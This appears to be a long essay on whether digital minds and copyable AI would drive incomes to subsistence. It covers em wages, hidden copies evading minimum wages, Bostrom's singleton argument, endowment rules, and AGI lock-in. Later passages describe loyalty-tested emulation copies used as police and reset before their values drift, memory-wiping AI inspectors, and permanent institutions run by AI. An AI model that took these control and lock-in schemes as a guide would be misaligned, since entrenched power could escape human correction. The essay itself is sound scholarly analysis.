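*The Age of Em* assumes that enough ems are willing to be copied and that they have not organised to avoid competing with each other. If one family of copies instead controlled every mind able to do the job in the example, it would earn the most after running costs with 2,500 copies at a wage of $2,000 each. Any further copy would lower the others' total pay by more than it earned above its own running cost. That wage is twice the running cost but still 98% below the starting wage. If two rival families each decided separately how many copies to run, the wage would be about $1,330, and with ten families it would be about $1,050.

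A monopoly does better when a lower price leads customers to buy only a little more. At an exponent of 0.9, it would hold the wage at $10,000. Hanson expected some families to centralise decisions about copying for this reason, and to charge well above running cost to recover their training costs. But they could easily lose control, since a thief who obtained one copy might make millions more.

Laws could have a larger effect than monopoly. In the example, a minimum wage of $10,000 would stop copying at 100 workers. A limit of 100 licences would produce the same wage, and the licence holders could collect $9,000 a year per copy, the difference between its output and its running cost. The same $9,000 would give people a reason to break the law. Hanson told io9 that employers would use hidden copies to evade minimum wages, that stopping them might take draconian enforcement, and that places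 with such laws would lose out to competitors.

Hanson made a similar case in 1994 against an outright ban on uploads, arguing that without a world government or strong treaties, some country would develop them anyway. *The Age of Em* allows that strong global coordination could restrict copying, but says this would need surveillance that is hard to manage. He may be too pessimistic here. A few hidden copies would barely lower wages, and enough copies to lower them substantially would need a great deal of hardware, power and cooling, which inspectors can find more easily than a file. Work done abroad would remain a problem, so the strength of this objection depends mainly on how many countries join in restricting copying.

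Suppose instead that hardware is scarce, and factories have built only enough for 100 copies. Customers compete for those workers, so the wage stays at $10,000. But anyone can make more copies of the mind, and every copy needs hardware, so the copies bid up the rent until it takes nearly the whole wage. Hardware that costs $1,000 a year to supply then rents for almost $10,000, and its owner keeps the difference. The digital workers are already at subsistence, while human workers in the same job still earn $10,000.

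In an email headed *Re: overpopulation - more*, Hanson wrote that different hardware requirements would change the size of the upload population, and perhaps its speed, but not the prediction of subsistence wages. This is right for the uploads, but the number of copies determines the wages of the humans who compete with them, so slow growth in hardware could protect human pay for years.

Competition for hardware also threatens older digital minds. If a new edition of a mind can earn $1,500 on a machine where the old one earns $1,000, the rent can rise to $1,500, which the old edition cannot pay. Shulman and Bostrom expect such pressure to cause obsolete minds to be erased frequently. They also note that wages that only cover a machine's running costs may support neither these minds nor humans.

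### Minds that someone owns

A mind that someone owns may earn no wage. In Hanson's growth model, human pay is the same whether machine workers are free and repay their debts or belong to investors, because in both cases investors add machines until the return falls to what the same hardware would earn elsewhere.

Ownership affects who receives the gap between the value of a digital mind's work and its running cost. Hanson argued in the io9 interview that slavery offers little profit when wages are near subsistence, because the gap is then small. His argument is weaker before wages fall that far. In the example, owning the first copy is worth $99,000 a year, and owning one of the first hundred is worth $9,000. The incentive to treat digital minds as property would be strongest at the start, when governments were deciding what rights those minds should have, but some incentive would remain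 under a lasting monopoly.

Hanson had expected emulations to arrive well before other human-level machines. He told io9 that researchers he had asked thought their fields had come only 5 to 10% of the way to human ability in twenty years. At that pace, the rest would take another two to four centuries. AI has advanced much faster since then, so software that firms train and own is now the more pressing case. Caplan had already objected, in another Econlib post (2016), that Hanson greatly overstated the difference between a world of ems and one of AI in general. On wages, Caplan has a point, because the growth model does not depend on how the machine workers were made.

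Today's AI systems fit the copying part of the argument well. A firm trains a model once, at great expense, and can then run as many copies as its computers can handle, each with the same skills from the start. The firm decides how many copies run, so nobody has to find a willing lawyer. The customer pays the firm, and the system receives only the computing it runs on.

The price may still stay above running cost. Developers who keep their models private can charge more as long as rivals have nothing nearly as good, and they have training costs to recover. Other developers publish their models, so any company with suitable hardware can offer them. This is close to free entry and should push the price towards the cost of computing. (Hanson foresaw "open source" ems, free for anyone to copy.) When chips are scarce, part of the price goes to the owners and makers of the hardware, as in the example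 with room for only 100 copies.

The price of running a model is also a poor guide to the wage at which a person could compete with it. Suppose a task takes a worker an hour and costs $50. An AI system succeeds at it half the time, and each attempt costs $1 to run and $10 for a person to check. A finished task then takes two attempts on average and costs $22, $20 of it for human checking. The system undercuts the worker who used to do the task but creates work for the person who checks it, so it is both a substitute and a complement in the terms of Hanson's model. Wages across an occupation would approach the cost of computing only if checking also became cheap and no other part of the job still required a person.

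Even then, the population might not be living at subsistence. If AI systems are tools, the population includes only humans, whose average income can rise while wages collapse, with the gains going to whoever owns the systems. If the systems are minds with interests of their own, they are part of the population too, and enough copies would bring average income down to the cost of running one.

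## The view that abundance can last without population control

Copied minds and families that have many children could bring scarcity back, but neither has done so yet. The simplest argument for lasting abundance is that people have been forecasting general poverty since 1798 and the forecasts keep failing. A more theoretical argument is that several processes might hold incomes above subsistence even if nobody can limit births worldwide.

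### Darwin's forecast for the year 2000

In 1956, Darwin paired his argument about the island with a shorter-range forecast. He expected four billion people by 2000, hungrier than the two and a half billion of his own day. He also expected that industry would not spread far in the poorer countries by then, partly because the world had too little lead, tin and copper. Demographers told him to expect six billion people by 2050, and he guessed that the world could not feed that many.

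The population passed six billion in 1999, half a century earlier than forecast. Food supply per person was by then roughly a fifth higher than in the early 1960s, although some 800 million people were still undernourished. Agricultural experts had told a United Nations conference in 1954 that farmers could probably double food production, and Darwin stressed that everything would have to go exactly right. In the event, the world's grain harvest more than doubled. A famine in China between 1959 and 1961, after Darwin's forecast, killed somewhere between 15 million and more than 40 million people, but its main cause was government policy. Later famines killed far fewer people, even as the population doubled. South Korea, Taiwan and then China industrialised.

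Darwin's population forecast was too low, and he was too pessimistic about food. The second error matters more, because the extra two billion people should have made hunger worse than he expected. He had relied on a short record from 1947 to 1953, when farm output rose by 8% and population by 11%, leaving about 3% less food per person. He assumed that population would keep growing faster than farm output.

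More recent pessimists have been more careful. In 2011 the economic historian Gregory Clark warned that high food and energy prices might be the start of a new age of scarcity. Bryan Caplan replied in Cato Unbound's *Want to Bet?* (2011) by offering to bet that world income per head would be no lower in 2020, 2030 or 2050. He called the past two centuries a better guide to the future than the 200,000 years before them. Clark then said that population growth would not lower incomes at current rates of technological advance, according to Cato Unbound's *Clark’s Muted Malthusianism* (2011). Caplan would have won the bet for 2020, when income per head was higher than in 2011 despite the pandemic.

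Clark had also named a warning sign, a renewed rise in the share of income that goes to owners of land and minerals. That share is b in the Malthusian formula, so a rise would mean that the fixed factor is becoming more important to production again.

### Simon's argument that people relieve scarcity

The economist Julian Simon offered a reason for the failed forecasts in *The Ultimate Resource* (1981). He argued that a growing population does cause shortages at first, but these raise prices, and high prices reward anyone who finds a new supply, a substitute or a way to use less. The solutions outlast the shortage, so people end up better off than if it had never happened. A larger population also has more people who might find a solution.

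In 1980 Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who had predicted mass starvation, that five metals would become cheaper over ten years. The five included copper and tin, two of the metals that had worried Darwin. All five fell in price, adjusted for inflation, and Ehrlich paid. The bet was a weak test, since metal prices swing widely from decade to decade and rose steeply in the 2000s.

Caplan makes a related objection to the Malthusian model in Econlib (2007). He grants that more people means less for each in the short run, as when a couple's first child cuts the family's income per head by a third. But he disputes that this holds in the long run, citing the economist Michael Kremer's finding that, through most of history, world population grew faster the larger it was. This is what one would expect if more people have more ideas and better techniques feed more people.

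In the notation of the first section, Simon's claim is that c, the response of technology to population, exceeds b, the weight of the fixed factor. If b is 0.5, doubling the population raises income per head by 15% when c is 0.7 and lowers it by 13% when c is 0.3. Kremer's evidence suggests that c is above zero but does not show that it exceeds b, because for most of the period he studied, better techniques led to more people and hardly any lasting rise in income per head.

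Simon's process also takes time, because a newborn needs food immediately but may take thirty years to invent something. That delay matters little when population doubles every century, but if the number of digital minds doubled every month, shortages could arrive well before solutions, even if many of the new minds did research.

### Why a long boom proves little

Critics usually respond to the record by arguing that the opposing theory also predicts a boom, however long, before scarcity returns, as on Darwin's island.

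How strongly the record counts against a pessimist therefore depends on what the pessimist predicted. Someone who in 1800 gave the boom an even chance of ending in each century would have given it only a one-in-four chance of lasting until now, so the record is substantial evidence against that view. Someone who put the chance of it ending at 5% a century would have given it a 90% chance of lasting this long, so its survival is almost no evidence against that view. Darwin made the first kind of forecast for the twentieth century and the second kind for later millennia, and his critics have refuted only the first.

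This defence makes the theory harder to test. A participant in a 2009 discussion of Hanson's forecasts complained that pessimists had been "cheerfully indifferent" to failure since Malthus, and asked what evidence could change their minds. Another participant replied that Hanson would be wrong if population could not grow as fast as he assumed, or if wealth could keep growing after people had put every atom to its best use. Researchers can study both questions now, so the theory's premises can be tested even if the outcome it predicts is thousands of years away.

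### Strong local defence

That discussion followed *Non-Malthusian Scenarios* (2009), a post on the forum LessWrong in which Wei Dai, a computer engineer, listed six ways humanity might avoid living near subsistence. One was a world government that controls population. Another was unlimited economic growth, which Caplan defended in Econlib (2009), arguing that people may come to value virtual goods as much as material ones. A third was recurring disaster, which would kill many people early but leave the survivors comfortable, as the Black Death did. The other three require no central power, endless growth or catastrophe.

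The first of these is defence, which would prevent what Darwin feared, growing populations swamping the others. Dai suggested that strong defensive technology, or the threat of mutual destruction, could let nations or even smaller communities limit their own numbers and keep everyone else out. This is population control, but each community would decide on it separately.

Hanson answered that such nations might well stay rich, but that this would not keep the world's median income high. Suppose that output depends only on natural resources, and that the nations limiting their births hold nine-tenths of those resources and live at ten times subsistence. The other nations have grown until the remaining tenth supports them only at subsistence. There are then ten people in the poor nations for every nine in the rich ones, so the median person lives at subsistence even though average income is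 more than five times that level.

Dai conceded that defence was not enough, and that most nations would also need some reason to limit births. But without strong defence, every nation would have to agree to limit births, so defence makes the requirement much easier to meet. He also asked why Hanson predicted the median and not the average. Hanson said that theory makes clearer predictions about medians, which Dai thought a poor reason for choosing what to forecast. Dai pointed out that if one person had half the world's income and everyone else lived at subsistence, that person could still preserve much of nature.

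A defended border also has to hold for as long as the neighbours keep growing. Another participant noted that Hanson was forecasting a roughly tenfold fall in living standards, far worse than the Great Depression, and that the prospect might set off wars of extermination. Rich nations might then use nuclear threats to limit their neighbours' populations as well as their own. That could be stable, but it would mean a few powers controlling births everywhere.

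### Machines per person as an advantage

Dai's second route would give nations a selfish reason to limit births. A nation's power depends on its mix of people and machines. If it spends too much on raising people and too little on building machines, it falls behind, and must either change course or submit to a stronger rival. Dai believed China adopted its one-child policy for this reason. Hanson first responded that Dai needed to learn more growth theory.

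Some months later, in *Capital In Conflict*, Hanson himself proposed something similar about the past. He observed that most recent pre-industrial societies were about 30 to 70% below their simple Malthusian limit, judging by the number of children per mother or the hours people worked. Englishwomen, for instance, married at about 26. Local customs can explain such restraint, but neighbours whose customs favoured denser populations should then have conquered the restrained societies. Hanson suggested that restrained societies had more capital per person, which helped them fight, intimidate or attract their neighbours.

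However, Hanson noted that interest rates had been far above population growth for thousands of years, so a family that saved and reinvested should have been able to outgrow all the others. Perhaps others stole its wealth. But then capital would have helped in conflicts between societies and hurt in conflicts within them, and Hanson was unsure that both could be true. When Dai pointed out the resemblance to his own idea, Hanson replied that the mix of people and capital that produces the most is now also close to the best mix for conflict.

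Levine and Modica (2013), in *Anti-Malthus*, developed a formal theory along these lines. They imagine a crowded society of subsistence farmers beside one that requires people to own property before they marry. The farmers have no time to spare from farming, so they cannot defend themselves against their well-fed and well-armed neighbours. In the model, strength depends on "free resources", the output left after a society has covered subsistence, incentives to work, and claims such as transfers and the consumption of its elite. A society at subsistence has no free resources, and a tiny, very rich one has a lot per person but little in total, so conflict favours a population size between the two.

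The Malthusian formula gives a rough idea of how rich the winners would be. If s is subsistence income, the total surplus is N(y − s), and it is largest when

y = s / (1 − b)

Income per head would be 3.3 times subsistence if land's weight, b, were 0.70, as estimated for medieval England, but only 1.4 times if it were 0.29, as estimated for 1860. Under this formula, better technology raises the population but leaves income per head unchanged. Levine and Modica regard that as a special case. Under other assumptions about production, they find that better technology can raise or lower income per head, and in some simple cases it does first one and then the other.

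So competition between states need not drive output per head down to subsistence, but ordinary people might not benefit from the surplus. If employers pay workers what an extra worker adds to output, the wage in this calculation is exactly s, and all the surplus goes to landowners or the state. Levine and Modica's winning societies direct their surplus towards state power, and a society that spent it on comfort would be weaker. Dai hoped that the same machines could make consumer goods in peacetime, which is plausible for factories but less plausible for military equipment such as missiles.

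The theory also assumes that each society can control its own births and that only societies eager to expand survive. An abstract for Caltech's *Bray Theory Workshop* describes a very similar model, in which conflict tends to produce a single dominant state, though bad luck eventually causes each one to fall. A world that begins without a central power may therefore spend much of its time under one.

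### Ideas and luxuries that compete with children

Dai's final route to lasting abundance without coordination is a contest between ideas and genes. An idea that persuades people to spend their effort spreading it instead of raising children has an advantage over other ideas. Genes that make people resist such ideas also have an advantage, but the ideas might stay ahead or regain the lead from time to time.

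Hanson objected that the same argument would apply to any use of resources other than spreading ideas, and asked why having children could not be a good way to spread them, as Darwin had expected of creeds. Dai answered that even if ideas spread this way came to dominate, a new idea could divert people from reproduction again at any moment. Others proposed entertainment so enjoyable that most people would not bother with children. A critic replied that the minority who resisted would multiply, and gave the Amish as an example. Dai then asked whether inventors could keep producing new distractions faster than people evolved to resist them. They probably could outpace genetic evolution, which takes generations. But religious communities can ban a new device within a year or two, so a distraction would have to overcome the community's rules as well as its members' instincts.

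Luxuries might also survive because they help people to reproduce. Dai noted that an expensive television can attract a mate. If everyone needs such things to find a partner, competition could keep spending on status high. Hanson expected some status spending in a subsistence life, but not 99% of all spending. Dai asked how sure he was that it would not be more than half, and Hanson did not give a figure. If half of spending went to status, people would have twice what they need for bare upkeep, and if 99% did, they would have a hundred times as much. In both cases the population would still be at subsistence, in the sense that births would equal deaths.

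Other luxuries, like the tiled roofs and pottery that Devereaux mentions, may not affect births or deaths. Dutta, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Entertaining Malthus*, add a good of this kind to the Malthusian model. An earlier abstract, in Equitable Growth's *Morning Must-Read*, calls food and this second good bread and circuses. Food per person may stay at subsistence while people have more and more of everything else, so living standards can rise indefinitely even though food still limits the population.

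One of the paper's authors has made a strong counterargument. If luxuries can improve without limit, living standards should have risen long before 1800. Wu (2015) attributes the lack of growth to selection between groups through migration, and proves that a very small bias in who moves where can suppress a strong tendency to grow. A group that is good at producing food has people to spare, and its emigrants can take their way of life with them. Luxuries are therefore safest where outsiders cannot easily move in, so this route to lasting abundance depends partly on defence.

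### Growing larger instead of multiplying

Another possibility, not on Dai's list, came up in the discussion. In the Malthusian model, individuals have a roughly fixed size, so more resources support more of them. A digital mind might instead use new hardware to enlarge itself. One participant compared this to bodybuilding, which leaves less food for each cell. Nobody considers the cells a poor population, though, and the person may be better off.

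Hanson replied that very poor people remain very poor however one groups them. This is true of minds that are already poor, since a thousand minds that each need their whole income for upkeep have nothing to pool. But if one mind took over the same hardware without making the thousand copies, and needed only a tenth of it to keep running, it would have nine-tenths left for whatever it values.

Dai asked what would stop the same competition among the larger minds. A large mind that spends its spare nine-tenths on pleasure will lose ground to one that spends it on acquiring more hardware or dividing into new large minds. So competition returns, but perhaps in a weaker form. Carl Shulman argued that a larger unit gives up less of its competitive advantage to maintain a given amount of wealth per head, so selection against wealth is less intense, and a smaller edge for defence over attack can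 protect that wealth. There would also be fewer competitors. Ten large minds that rarely divide provide little variation for selection, and could reach an agreement more easily than ten billion small ones.

Such a mind would have to prevent its own parts from multiplying in ways that harm it. Human bodies do this with chemical signals that limit cell division, and with an immune system that destroys most of the cells that keep dividing anyway. Cancer develops when both fail. The participant who suggested larger minds accepted that one mind made of all humanity would be a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the top.

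### Excluding every alternative

Dai's broader point was that before calling a distant outcome likely, a forecaster should ask whether every way it could fail has a low probability, and whether the list of ways is complete. Small probabilities add up, so if six escapes were independent and each had a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 47%. Escapes that nobody has thought of would raise it further. The suggestion about larger minds, made in reply to a list meant to be complete, shows how easy they are to miss.

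The arithmetic somewhat overstates the optimists' case. The escapes are not independent, since several rely on strong defence, and each must last as long as the pressure to multiply does. Unknown possibilities also include unknown ways of becoming poor. One participant asked Dai why it should be harder to be sure that future people will be poor than to be sure they will be rich. Dai agreed that the two were roughly equally hard. He was arguing only that Hanson might be too confident. Hanson said that he was offering best estimates, not 99.9% certainty.

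Hanson's side has one advantage in that it can forecast a return to subsistence without specifying how it would happen, since selection can get around any particular obstacle. But subsistence has not proved permanent either, because incomes rose above it in a way that Malthus did not foresee.

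## The view that abundance lasts only if reproduction is governed

Strong borders, expensive luxuries and larger minds might each limit population growth, but agents that spend more on reproduction would still leave more descendants wherever those limits failed. Some philosophers infer that abundance can last only if society deliberately removes this advantage. Bostrom made this argument in the 2004 paper that describes uploads doubling in number within days. He thought that only a singleton, a power with no rivals, could remove the advantage permanently.

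### Bostrom's argument for a singleton

Bostrom wanted to protect eudaemonic agents, which keep consciousness and activities valued for their own sake, such as music and friendship, even when this makes them less efficient. He feared that more efficient agents without these qualities would replace them. The argument also applies to abundance, because an agent that spends part of its income on living well can make fewer copies of itself than one that spends all of it on copying.

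Bostrom considers two remedies: preventing the more competitive types from arising, or changing the conditions that make them successful. Prevention does not work for long. Careful copying can eliminate random errors, but new types also appear when minds learn, enhance themselves, adopt new ideas or combine parts taken from several minds. Stopping all of this might require a society to ban experiment and reform, which he considers undesirable in itself. Also, some people alive today would probably upload themselves, make many copies and give up leisure if they could. If one upload in a million did this, and its copies doubled every month while everyone else's numbers stayed constant, the copies would make up half the population after 20 months.

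That leaves the second remedy, in which a society can use the laws, institutions and social attitudes that already affect who leaves descendants to favour eudaemonic agents. It need only restrain competitors that would shrink the eudaemonic agents' total resources. Many others would be harmless or useful, and property-owning robots without consciousness might even increase the resources available to everyone else.

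Bostrom prefers taxes and subsidies to bans. His example is outsourcing, in which an upload hires specialised modules to do its arithmetic, then its talking, and eventually its decision-making. A ban would sacrifice all the gains from outsourcing, whereas a tax would allow it to continue where the gains are largest, and the revenue could support minds that still do these tasks themselves.

Suppose eudaemonic agents increase their wealth by 6% a year and their competitors by 10%, and each group starts with half of all wealth. Without intervention, the eudaemonic share falls to a tenth in about 60 years. A yearly tax of 2% on the competitors' wealth, paid to the eudaemonic agents, keeps the shares equal while the economy grows by 8% a year. Banning the competitors' methods would also keep the shares equal, but growth would drop to 6%. Protecting a share of only one-tenth would require a tax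 of 0.4%, and the economy would grow by 9.6%. A tax on each new copy could restrain population growth in the same way.

People who value eudaemonic lives could pay for them out of their own pockets, so the case for government action needs a further argument. Bostrom gives three reasons why a free market might fail:

- **Theft.** The competitors might seize property in a coup, or influence governments to pass laws in their favour. Since they are more productive, he expects more wealth to flow to them than from them. Enforcing existing property rights would also do nothing about resources that nobody owns yet.
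- **Changing values.** Eudaemonic agents might lose their preferences over time, or have offspring who do not share them. Unless equally many agents changed in the other direction, the type would dwindle.
- **Free riding.** A million people may all want eudaemonic agents to exist in the distant future, but each knows that one contribution makes almost no difference. They spend their money on other things, and the type disappears although everyone would have preferred to save it.

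The free-rider problem matters less for abundance than for the survival of a way of life, because people who want to stay rich have a selfish reason to protect their wealth. To guard against unwanted changes in values, Bostrom suggests a "safety pact" in which an upload, before altering its own mind, makes a copy of itself and authorises the copy to reverse the change, though this protects only agents who want protection.

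A country that favours eudaemonic agents will produce less than it could, so rivals that pursue only output will outgrow it. Selection then operates between countries instead of within them. A country that foresees this may abandon its policy before any rival overtakes it. A singleton has no rivals, so it can produce less than it could without being outgrown. Bostrom stresses that a singleton need not be a world state. It could be a dictatorship, a democracy, a superintelligent machine, a lasting alliance or even a moral code that includes its own enforcement, and it could leave most of life unregulated.

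A country that limits copying on its own loses more the stricter its limit is. In the earlier example of digital workers, a copy costs $1,000 a year to run and the wage falls with the square root of the number of copies. If the wage equals what one more copy adds to output, a country with free copying ends up with 10,000 copies and has $10 million a year left after running costs. A country that stops at 100 copies keeps the wage at $10,000 but has $1.9 million left for investment or defence. One that stops at 2,500 copies has $7.5 million left, and its workers earn twice their running cost.

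A mild limit is therefore much easier to sustain than a strict one, and strong defences might make up for the missing quarter. But if rivals reinvest what they have left, even a small yearly disadvantage grows large over time. Bostrom's conclusion holds when growth decides conflicts and attackers have the advantage, and it weakens when either condition fails.

### Limits on copying and votes for copies

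Shulman and Bostrom imagine that people could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. They think societies would soon restrict its use, since a few people would otherwise create huge numbers of children they could not support. Parents might have to post a bond large enough to meet a child's needs, or the state might issue a limited number of permits. If such rules would be acceptable for humans who could reproduce this quickly, similar rules may be acceptable for digital minds that can.

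They answer the charge of discrimination by basing the limit on how fast someone can reproduce. A law that restricted digital minds because they run on silicon would be unjust, in their view, if it left a human with the same mind unrestricted. A law that restricted anyone who can reproduce within minutes would treat both alike. Humans would need no limit under this test as long as they reproduce slowly, although Darwin's argument about fertile minorities would eventually apply to them too.

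In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) "very tentatively" offer further reasons for regulating reproduction. They cite the threat to any guaranteed income, and also point out that firms and governments that make minds for profit or power may lack a parent's concern for them, so the law would have to prevent the creation of minds whose lives would be bad.

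Anyone able to make thousands of minds that reliably support one cause could also use their votes to win elections. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people who copy themselves might have to share their vote with their copies. If one voter made nine copies, each of the ten would have a tenth of a vote, so copying would bring no political advantage. But a copy that had lived separately for fifty years would still have only a tenth of a vote. Such copies might come to outnumber everyone else, and they would have good reason to overturn the rule.

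One way to prevent this, the paper suggests, is to create a large majority of digital minds that live well and want to preserve the arrangement. This raises the question of whether it is fair to design minds to agree. Bostrom and Shulman do not think it is generally wrong to give an AI particular motives, but they warn that an AI's consent is weak protection when its maker has engineered that consent.

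*Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* objects that the proposals it discusses are too conservative and too anthropomorphic, like an attempt to extend the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to a world where its basic concepts no longer apply. The objection is serious for any rule that counts minds. If minds can merge, share modules or expand, a law that allows each person one copy is hard to interpret and easy to evade. A limit on hardware or energy would remove the need to count minds, but it would not ensure that they lived well.

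Another proposal is to delay creating digital minds, which are computer systems capable of subjective experience. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts and asked whether a moratorium until 2040 would be good or bad. Opinions were mixed but leaned slightly in favour. A moratorium would allow time to prepare, but the first digital minds might then arrive in a more dangerous situation. The experts' median estimate was that, if the first digital mind arrived by 2040, digital minds would have as much total capacity for welfare as a billion humans within five years. Caviola and Saad knew of no government with a plan for this. They caution that their sample probably overrepresents people who consider the subject important.

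### An endowment rule worked out

The bond that Shulman and Bostrom mention could cover a mind's needs for a limited time or for good. In the strictest case, the creator must provide capital whose return pays the running cost indefinitely. If a mind costs c a year to run and capital earns a yearly return of r after inflation, the endowment is

E = c / r

If a mind costs $1,000 a year to run and investments return 4% a year, each mind needs an endowment of $25,000. A fortune of $25 million can then support at most 1,000 minds, and that number can rise only as the fortune grows.

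The rule would greatly slow copying. Suppose a mind has its $25,000 endowment and a job that pays exactly its running cost. If it lives on its wage and reinvests the return on its capital, it will have enough to endow one copy after about 18 years. Without the rule, a lender could finance a copy immediately, as long as the copy could earn enough to cover its running cost. If wages later fell to zero, the mind could still live on its endowment, but it could never save enough for another copy.

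However, this endowment guarantees only subsistence. The owner of $25 billion could legally turn it into a million minds that each live on $1,000 a year. To keep incomes at ten times the running cost, the law would have to require an endowment of $250,000 per mind. Owners who gave each mind only the minimum could make the most copies from a given fortune, so average income would tend to drift down to whatever level the law required. The endowment rule works like late marriage in the Malthusian model, since it raises the income at which the population stops growing.

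The rule also depends on the return and the running cost staying roughly constant. If the return fell to 2%, the $25,000 would produce $500 a year, half of what the mind needs. If competition for scarce hardware doubled the running cost, the return would again cover only half of it. The law could reduce both risks by requiring creators to hand over hardware and a share in an energy supply instead of money. It would also need to prevent the mind from spending its capital, perhaps by requiring that the capital be held in a trust that pays out only the return.

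The advantage of an endowment rule over a fixed quota is that nobody has to decide how many minds there should be. Its drawback is that only the rich can reproduce. A quota could give everyone the same number of permits, but poor minds might sell theirs. Both rules fail if a neighbouring country allows free copying and its minds can move or trade across the border.

### Could a limit last?

A limit on reproduction would have to last far longer than the few centuries that Darwin thought a world government could last. If an authority has a 10% chance of collapsing in each century, it has about a 35% chance of surviving for a thousand years and almost no chance of surviving for a million. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it would need a risk of collapse of about 1 in 14,000 per century, far lower than that of any government so far.

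Digital minds could make the problem more urgent. Bostrom and Shulman point out that if wars and revolutions kept happening at their usual intervals, but on the timescale of fast digital minds, one human lifetime would include an implausible number of them. In a society that thinks and acts 1,000 times as fast as ours, a government that its citizens experienced as lasting three centuries would last under four months of our time.

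Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do almost any intellectual work people can do, would remove the usual causes of political decay. Human rulers die and their successors may want something else, officials can be disloyal, and later generations reinterpret the founders' intentions. Without these causes, lock-in could occur, meaning that institutions or values stay fixed for a very long time and resist change. A digital institution could store its founding values in many places, with error correction, and keep copies of minds that understood those values to consult in any dispute. AI systems with the same goals could do its work. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue its purpose for at least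 millions of years.

The argument depends on engineers being able to give AI systems lasting goals that match their makers' intentions. Without that ability, the institution would preserve the wrong goals or none at all. The argument concerns what would be possible and gives no reason to expect the locked-in values to be good. Holden Karnofsky had relied on the idea of societies stable for billions of years in his essays on AI. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he called his treatment of lock-in a weak point because no in-depth technical report supported it. *AGI and Lock-in* supplies much of the missing detail, but nobody can test whether an institution would last a million years.

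Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, had already described how emulations might staff such an institution. A superorganism, in his sense, is a group of related emulations willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Its managers could test one emulation exhaustively for loyalty, save its state and make as many copies as they needed for an army, a civil service or a police force. After a short period of work, they would replace each copy with a fresh one from the same saved state, before experience could change its values.

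Some people might accept deletion on these terms. More than a third of the philosophers in a 2009 survey believed, or leaned towards believing, that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Someone with that view might regard deletion and replacement as little worse than forgetting an evening. Shulman expects competition to favour such people. Employers could save an emulation at its most alert, run a copy for each short task and delete it afterwards, which might multiply output severalfold. They could also test training methods on thousands of copies and keep only the best. Superorganisms could therefore dominate an unregulated market, and would then form a singleton more easily than human states.

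Hanson disagreed in *Shulman On Superorgs*. He observed that shared values hold a small group, such as a team, together much better than a large one, such as a nation. Even minds with identical values can coordinate badly. Copies that adapt to different jobs may be impossible to merge again, so an organisation that keeps returning to one saved mind would give up much of what its members learn. Contracts and property rights could achieve most of the same gains without requiring devotion. An emulation could agree before its creation to start with certain resources and to have its life end when it could no longer pay for itself.

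His objection weakens the claim that markets would produce superorganisms on a world scale more than it weakens the idea of using copies as police, because inspectors need reliability more than originality. The computing required may be a greater obstacle. Shulman suggests that a government could have one loyal copy for each of the other residents, but if the copies used as much hardware as the residents did, supervision would take up half of the society's computing.

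Hanson's *Will World Government Rot?* raises a different worry, that a world government might decay as it ages. Large software systems become harder to change as their parts grow more entangled, until their owners discard them and start again. Legal systems also become more complex with age, older firms grow more slowly, and empires rise and fall. Competitors normally replace what has decayed, but a world government would have none. Saved minds and error correction would not solve this, because an institution can preserve its values perfectly yet fail to adapt to a changing world. Hanson asks whether a very simple and modular system might escape decay. An authority that enforced only an endowment rule would have fewer parts to become entangled than one that regulated the whole economy.

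A society with a firm limit on births would stay as rich as it was when progress stopped. But it would be more vulnerable to a new disease or an exhausted resource, and its inhabitants would miss out on whatever further progress might have brought.

### Hidden copies, tyranny and the freedom to reproduce

A limit on copying digital minds would have to apply to private computers. Bostrom and Shulman think society would need to govern any hardware that could run a digital mind, partly to stop people from secretly creating or mistreating minds. They propose using digital minds as inspectors. An inspector would have full access to a computer, report only whether a crime was taking place, and then discard its memories of the inspection. The inspector's code would be published so that anyone could check it. Cryptography might still make some activities easier to hide.

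Inspectors would not have to find every copy. If hidden copies double every month, inspectors must find and remove at least half of them each month to stop the hidden population from growing. If a shortage of illegal hardware slows the doubling to once a year, removing about 6% a month is enough. Controlling the hardware supply would therefore make inspection much easier, although one undiscovered group could rebuild the hidden population once controls relaxed.

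The powers that make a limit enforceable could also make a tyranny permanent. Bostrom acknowledged this risk in his conclusion, where he separated whether only a singleton could prevent disaster from what people should do now. Shulman wrote that the same loyal copies could enforce a liberal constitution or "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* emphasises that people could not escape a bad world government by moving. Under separate governments they can, and the threat of losing them gives rulers a reason to behave better.

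A singleton that governed only reproduction would answer part of this objection, since people could still move between countries with different laws on everything else. But finding hidden copies would require surveillance that gave even this narrow authority access to every powerful computer in the world, and the authority might later expand its powers. The danger is greatest when the rules can't be reversed. Bostrom and Shulman advise against making too many permanent choices early, especially changes that remove the will to undo them. A limit that expired unless the singleton's members renewed it would follow that advice, though it would also give opponents a regular chance to abolish it. Fast copying would leave little time to correct a lapse, because a population that doubled every month would be about 4,000 times as large after a year.

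Restricting reproduction also does moral harm, even when no tyrant is involved. The best-known example is China's one-child policy, which officials often enforced through coerced abortions and sterilisations. Limits on digital copying differ in that they need not involve anyone's body, and they could be lifted for a mind once it can provide an endowment. Bostrom and Shulman say that freedom of reproduction would have to be adapted for AIs with superhuman abilities to reproduce, much as campaign finance laws limit the political spending of billionaires.

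A limit on copies would also prevent many lives that might have been good. Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds may eventually produce far more well-being than humans can from the same resources, and many moral views would count it as a great loss never to create them. They consider dividing resources as a compromise. If humans kept 0.01% and digital minds received the rest, the outcome would be 99.99% as good as possible for someone who cares only about total well-being. Humans might still find it more than 90% as desirable as having everything, because the economy would be so large. Reproduction would still need governing to protect the human share, but the limit could allow an enormous population.

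### Whether treaties could replace a single authority

Bostrom counts a stable alliance of leading powers as a singleton, so a treaty that nobody could leave would meet his requirements. An agreement among powers that distrust one another and are free to withdraw is a harder case.

For such powers, Shulman proposes joint inspection teams. Each team would include copies of trusted minds from every member state, and each copy could raise the alarm on its own. To prevent spying, the teams could send only short public messages, and their members would regularly return to a saved state and so forget what they had seen. A government could then admit foreign inspectors without revealing secrets that might help an attacker. This would remove one of the main obstacles to arms inspections between human states.

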